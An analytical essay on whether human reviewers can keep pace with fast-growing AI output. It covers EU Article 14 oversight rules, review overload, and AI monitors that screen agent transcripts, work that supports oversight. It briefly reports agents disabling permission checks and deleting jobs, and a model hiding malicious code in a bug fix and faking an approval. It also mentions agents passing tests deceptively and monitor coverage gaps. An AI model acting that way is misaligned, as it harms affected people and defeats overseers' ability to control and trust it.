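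Costs may fall even faster, according to Fang Lei, the chairman of the Chinese AI company DataCanvas. Xinhua quotes him as saying that tokens could cost a thousandth of today's price within three years. Goldman's rate would bring costs down to between a sixteenth and a thirty-seventh of today's level over the same period. Fang's company sells AI infrastructure, so he has an interest in predicting cheap tokens.

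The prices customers pay give mixed evidence. YipitData, a market research firm, found that the average price on OpenRouter fell about 15 percent in the first three months of 2026, partly because users chose cheaper models. *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports discounts of up to 50 percent during a shopping festival in November. A temporary discount is weak evidence of what it costs to generate text, but it makes new uses cheaper to try.

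Agents could add much more output, because each one can write more than its user has time to read. In Goldman's simulation, an agent that manages a person's email writes 22,800 tokens a day, which would take over an hour to read. The coding agent's 820,000 tokens would take 43 hours to read and about 205 to inspect as code.

Most office workers do not use such agents yet. Goldman expects 12 percent of knowledge workers to use them in 2030 and 37 percent in 2040. If adoption is faster, AI output could keep growing quickly even after today's heaviest users stop increasing their use.

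### One and two years ahead

The projections below start from the middle estimate for June 2026, 67 trillion output tokens a day, and hold reading capacity constant. The main figures use a halving time of 6.4 months. The lower end of each range uses 4.4 months, based on Google's recent growth and no fall in the output share. The upper end uses 10.5 months, based on Goldman's forecast. China's growth, by CAICT's count, is faster than this range allows, but the whole world is unlikely to sustain that rate for two years.

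| Readers | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 billion literate adults, 16 hours | 2,500% | 680% (380–1,100%) | 190% (57–510%) |
| 5.5 billion literate adults, 1 hour | 160% | 43% (24–71%) | 12% (4–32%) |
| 30 million reviewers, 2 hours, reading | 1.7% | 0.47% (0.26–0.78%) | 0.13% (0.04–0.35%) |
| 30 million reviewers, 2 hours, inspecting code | 0.36% | 0.10% (0.05–0.16%) | 0.03% (0.01–0.07%) |
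| 10,000 specialists, 6 hours | 0.0017% | 0.0005% (0.0003–0.0008%) | 0.0001% (0.00004–0.0004%) |

In the middle case, an hour a day stopped being enough around October 2026 for the world's adults to read all AI output. Sixteen hours a day would stop being enough around the end of 2028.

The ranges in the table reflect only different growth rates. The starting values are also uncertain by a factor of about 3.2, but with a halving time of 6.4 months, an error that large moves each date by only about 11 months. The adults' hour could have stopped being enough as early as the end of 2025 or could remain enough until September 2027.

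Growth in the number of developers would hardly change the reviewers' figures. If the workforce grew 10 percent a year, the reviewers' fraction in mid-2028 would be 0.16 percent instead of 0.13 percent. To keep reading 1.7 percent of AI output, the workforce would have to grow from 30 million to 110 million by mid-2027 and to about 400 million by mid-2028.

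## Does it matter if people cannot read most AI output?

In mid-2026, 30 million reviewers could have read about 1.7 percent of AI output, and that share is falling. This matters wherever a law or company policy relies on a person to check what an AI system produces. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to define and document how people oversee their AI systems, and that company guidelines commonly require a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect.

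A reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some way to change the outcome, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Without these, approval is largely a formality. The share of AI output that people can read relates only to time, so a reviewer could have plenty of time and still be unable to stop anything.

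### What Article 14 requires

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. They would usually not apply to an ordinary chatbot or coding assistant. The rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for one list of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

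The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

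The article does not require anyone to read every output, and it sets no minimum time for a review. It requires a check of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

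A low readable fraction therefore doesn't put a company in breach of Article 14. A bank could let software assess loan applications while its staff examine unusual cases and keep the power to halt the system. But the oversight has to be effective and match the system's risks. If wrong decisions look just like right ones, staff who examine only unusual cases will miss them. Naito criticizes such rules for specifying what reviewers must do but not how they are to keep up as the volume grows.

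### When does review become nominal?

Naito argues that people can review outputs properly only if:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L persistently exceeds C, reviewers keep approving outputs without really examining them.

An institution may not notice when its reviewers start missing more errors. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a month, 10 percent contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. They find 80 and miss 20. If applications double and hurried reviewers catch only 40 percent, they miss 120 but still find 80, so the number of errors in the office's records doesn't change.

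Some evidence suggests that review is worse when reviewers have less time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

In Naito's account, three conditions make the overload last. People or organisations must be accountable for the errors they detect, review capacity must grow slowly, and anyone must be able to submit material, so that the volume does not depend on how much reviewers can handle. He also limits the argument to fields where errors can cause severe harm and no mechanical test can show whether an output is correct. Patent examination, court filings and scientific peer review meet these criteria, but a hospital whose own doctors use AI for diagnosis does not, because the number of diagnoses depends on the number of patients.

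Volume has already jumped in at least one of these fields. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but a single month doesn't establish a trend.

Hiring more reviewers or reading for longer only delays the overload if the work keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. At 30 percent annual growth, doubling review capacity delays it by 2.6 years.

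Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review by capping submissions per person and requiring unusually long or complex ones to wait. In his simulation, this postpones overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review. Most of the advantage disappears if submitters learn within about six years to get around the measure of complexity. He chose the simulation's parameters instead of estimating them from data, and he calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis.

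Most AI output does not meet Naito's conditions, because nobody submits it for formal review and a company can limit how many agents its own staff run. But review can thin out inside a company too, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation". Reviewers start to trust the system and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to review. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails, so it is only mildly reassuring that the company's code did not break more often. Naito suggests a better test, slipping known errors into the material to see how many the reviewers catch.

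More accurate models would help less if they also increase volume. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. If the error rate instead fell to a quarter of its original level, harmful approvals would fall by 25 percent.

### Does the total count the right text?

Google's figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month mostly reflected computing effort, not real use or practical value, according to The Decoder. Even the message "Hi" can set off dozens of processing steps in a reasoning model. A company's token total can therefore rise steeply while its users receive no more text.

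Dividing by output tokens instead of processed tokens removes the repeated input but keeps the reasoning, which may be worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI adds that this depends on the reasoning staying informative and legible.

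A lot of other output consists of abandoned drafts, repetition and messages to software. If people could safely ignore 99 percent of the 67 trillion tokens that AI systems write in a day, the 30 million reviewers could each spend two hours a day and together read the rest, or inspect about a third of it as carefully as they would review code. This is a strong reason not to worry about the total, but someone has to know which 1 percent matters.

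Skipping everything written for other programs would be a poor way to choose what to read. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

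Chat is different because each answer already has a reader. Someone who asks for a recipe can easily read the answer even though other people receive trillions of tokens, so we can't tell from the world total whether any one user can keep up.

But the user may not be the person who would be harmed, and may even be causing the harm. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because each request in a hacking campaign may look harmless. It has caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or keys, but only by looking across many requests rather than reading a single conversation.

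### Counting decisions instead of text

A few actions usually matter far more than the rest of what a model writes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking test 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. To prevent harm, someone would need to find those 19 actions, which could be a tiny part of the transcripts.

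The share of decisions that people review may therefore matter more than the share of tokens they read. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends restricting what a system can do without further authorisation and directing people's attention to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. The two-person rule in Article 14 likewise applies to each identification that someone wants to act on, however much text the system produced.

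There are too many decisions for people to check one by one, though. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, which is about 6,100 a day for each of its estimated 5,300 employees. At five seconds per decision, checking them all would take every employee eight and a half hours a day. If only one decision in 1,000 needed a ten-minute review, about 670 people working full-time could do it.

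That one decision is hard to pick out. In the most serious of the 19 actions, an agent submitted a real bug fix with malicious code hidden inside to a public software project, then used a second account to fake an approval of the change. In a list of decisions, this might look like a routine repair that had already passed review.

### Inspecting a 300-line code change

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens while producing a 300-line code change. The example is invented, but this kind of work is common. *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges.

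At 10 tokens a line, the change contains about 3,000 tokens, or 1.5 percent of what the agent wrote. The table uses the ordinary reading speed of 19,000 tokens an hour and the inspection speed of 400 lines an hour. The last row assumes that a second model reads the whole record and marks 2 percent of it for a person to read.

| What the reviewer does | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything the agent wrote | 200,000 tokens | 10.5 hours |
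| Inspects the change | 300 lines | 45 minutes |
| Inspects the change and reads the marked passages | 300 lines and 4,000 tokens | 58 minutes |

Inspecting only the change is 14 times as fast as reading everything. If all 67 trillion output tokens a day came from jobs like this one, 30 million reviewers working two hours a day could inspect about 24 percent of the changes. But output growth at the recent rate would cancel this one-off gain in about two years.

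A reviewer who read only the 300 lines would also not see whether the agent had read a password file, deleted data or contacted an outside server along the way. The reviewer would not learn how many earlier attempts had failed, or whether the agent had admitted in its reasoning that the last one merely got past the tests. The reviewer might also overlook a part of the task that the agent had skipped, because there would be no lines for it to inspect.

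Reading everything is unrealistic because it would take at least seven sessions of the length Smart Bear recommends, and the reviewer would still have to inspect the code. The 13 extra minutes in the last row look like a much better use of time, provided the second model marks the right passages.

### Can models do the reading?

AI developers already use models to read most of what their agents write. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitors more than 99.9 percent of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor normally receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, and sends people only the interactions that look problematic.

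*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter commentary, condenses more detailed figures that Anthropic has published. One monitor checks only the model's output. A newer one also checks the prompts but covers much less of the traffic. Both apply to most internal users.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
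| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding agents | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompts and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. The 50 or so transcripts that staff read each week come from what these monitors flag.

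The low rates matter because, according to rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic where the monitor reads only 0.2 percent of transcripts. If it picks transcripts at random, each one has a 1 in 500 chance of being read, and it would take nearly 350 bad transcripts to give the monitor an even chance of reading at least one.

Monitors can also miss problems in the text they do read. According to thezvi, the automated filter between the monitors and the staff cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also removed most of the real problems. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system and found several new ones.

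Still, models can search more records than people could ever read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes the company's search for tests in which its models had reached the open internet by mistake. An automated search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At ten minutes each, those alone would have taken 5,300 employees about 36 working days to read. Anthropic also used its own models for the closer review and eventually identified four incidents.

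The search started late, though. The models could have read the transcripts earlier, but nobody had told them to. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic began reviewing these transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

Automated checks can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. The gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic later had a model search the saved conversations and, according to rud.is, found no evidence of worrying misuse.

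Naito objects that if AI checks AI, someone must then check the checker. If nobody does, a person who approves its verdict is certifying something that no one has reviewed. But checking a monitor takes far less reading than doing its job. If staff plant 300 examples of misbehaviour at random and the monitor catches them all, the staff can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of examples like these.

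The planted examples only cover misbehaviour that the staff thought of. A monitor may also share blind spots with the agent it watches, especially if the same company trained both. To find other failures, people would have to read some transcripts that the monitor did not flag. If one in 10,000 of these contained a serious problem, staff would need to read about 30,000, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of reading at least one with a problem. At 50 a week, that would take more than 11 years.
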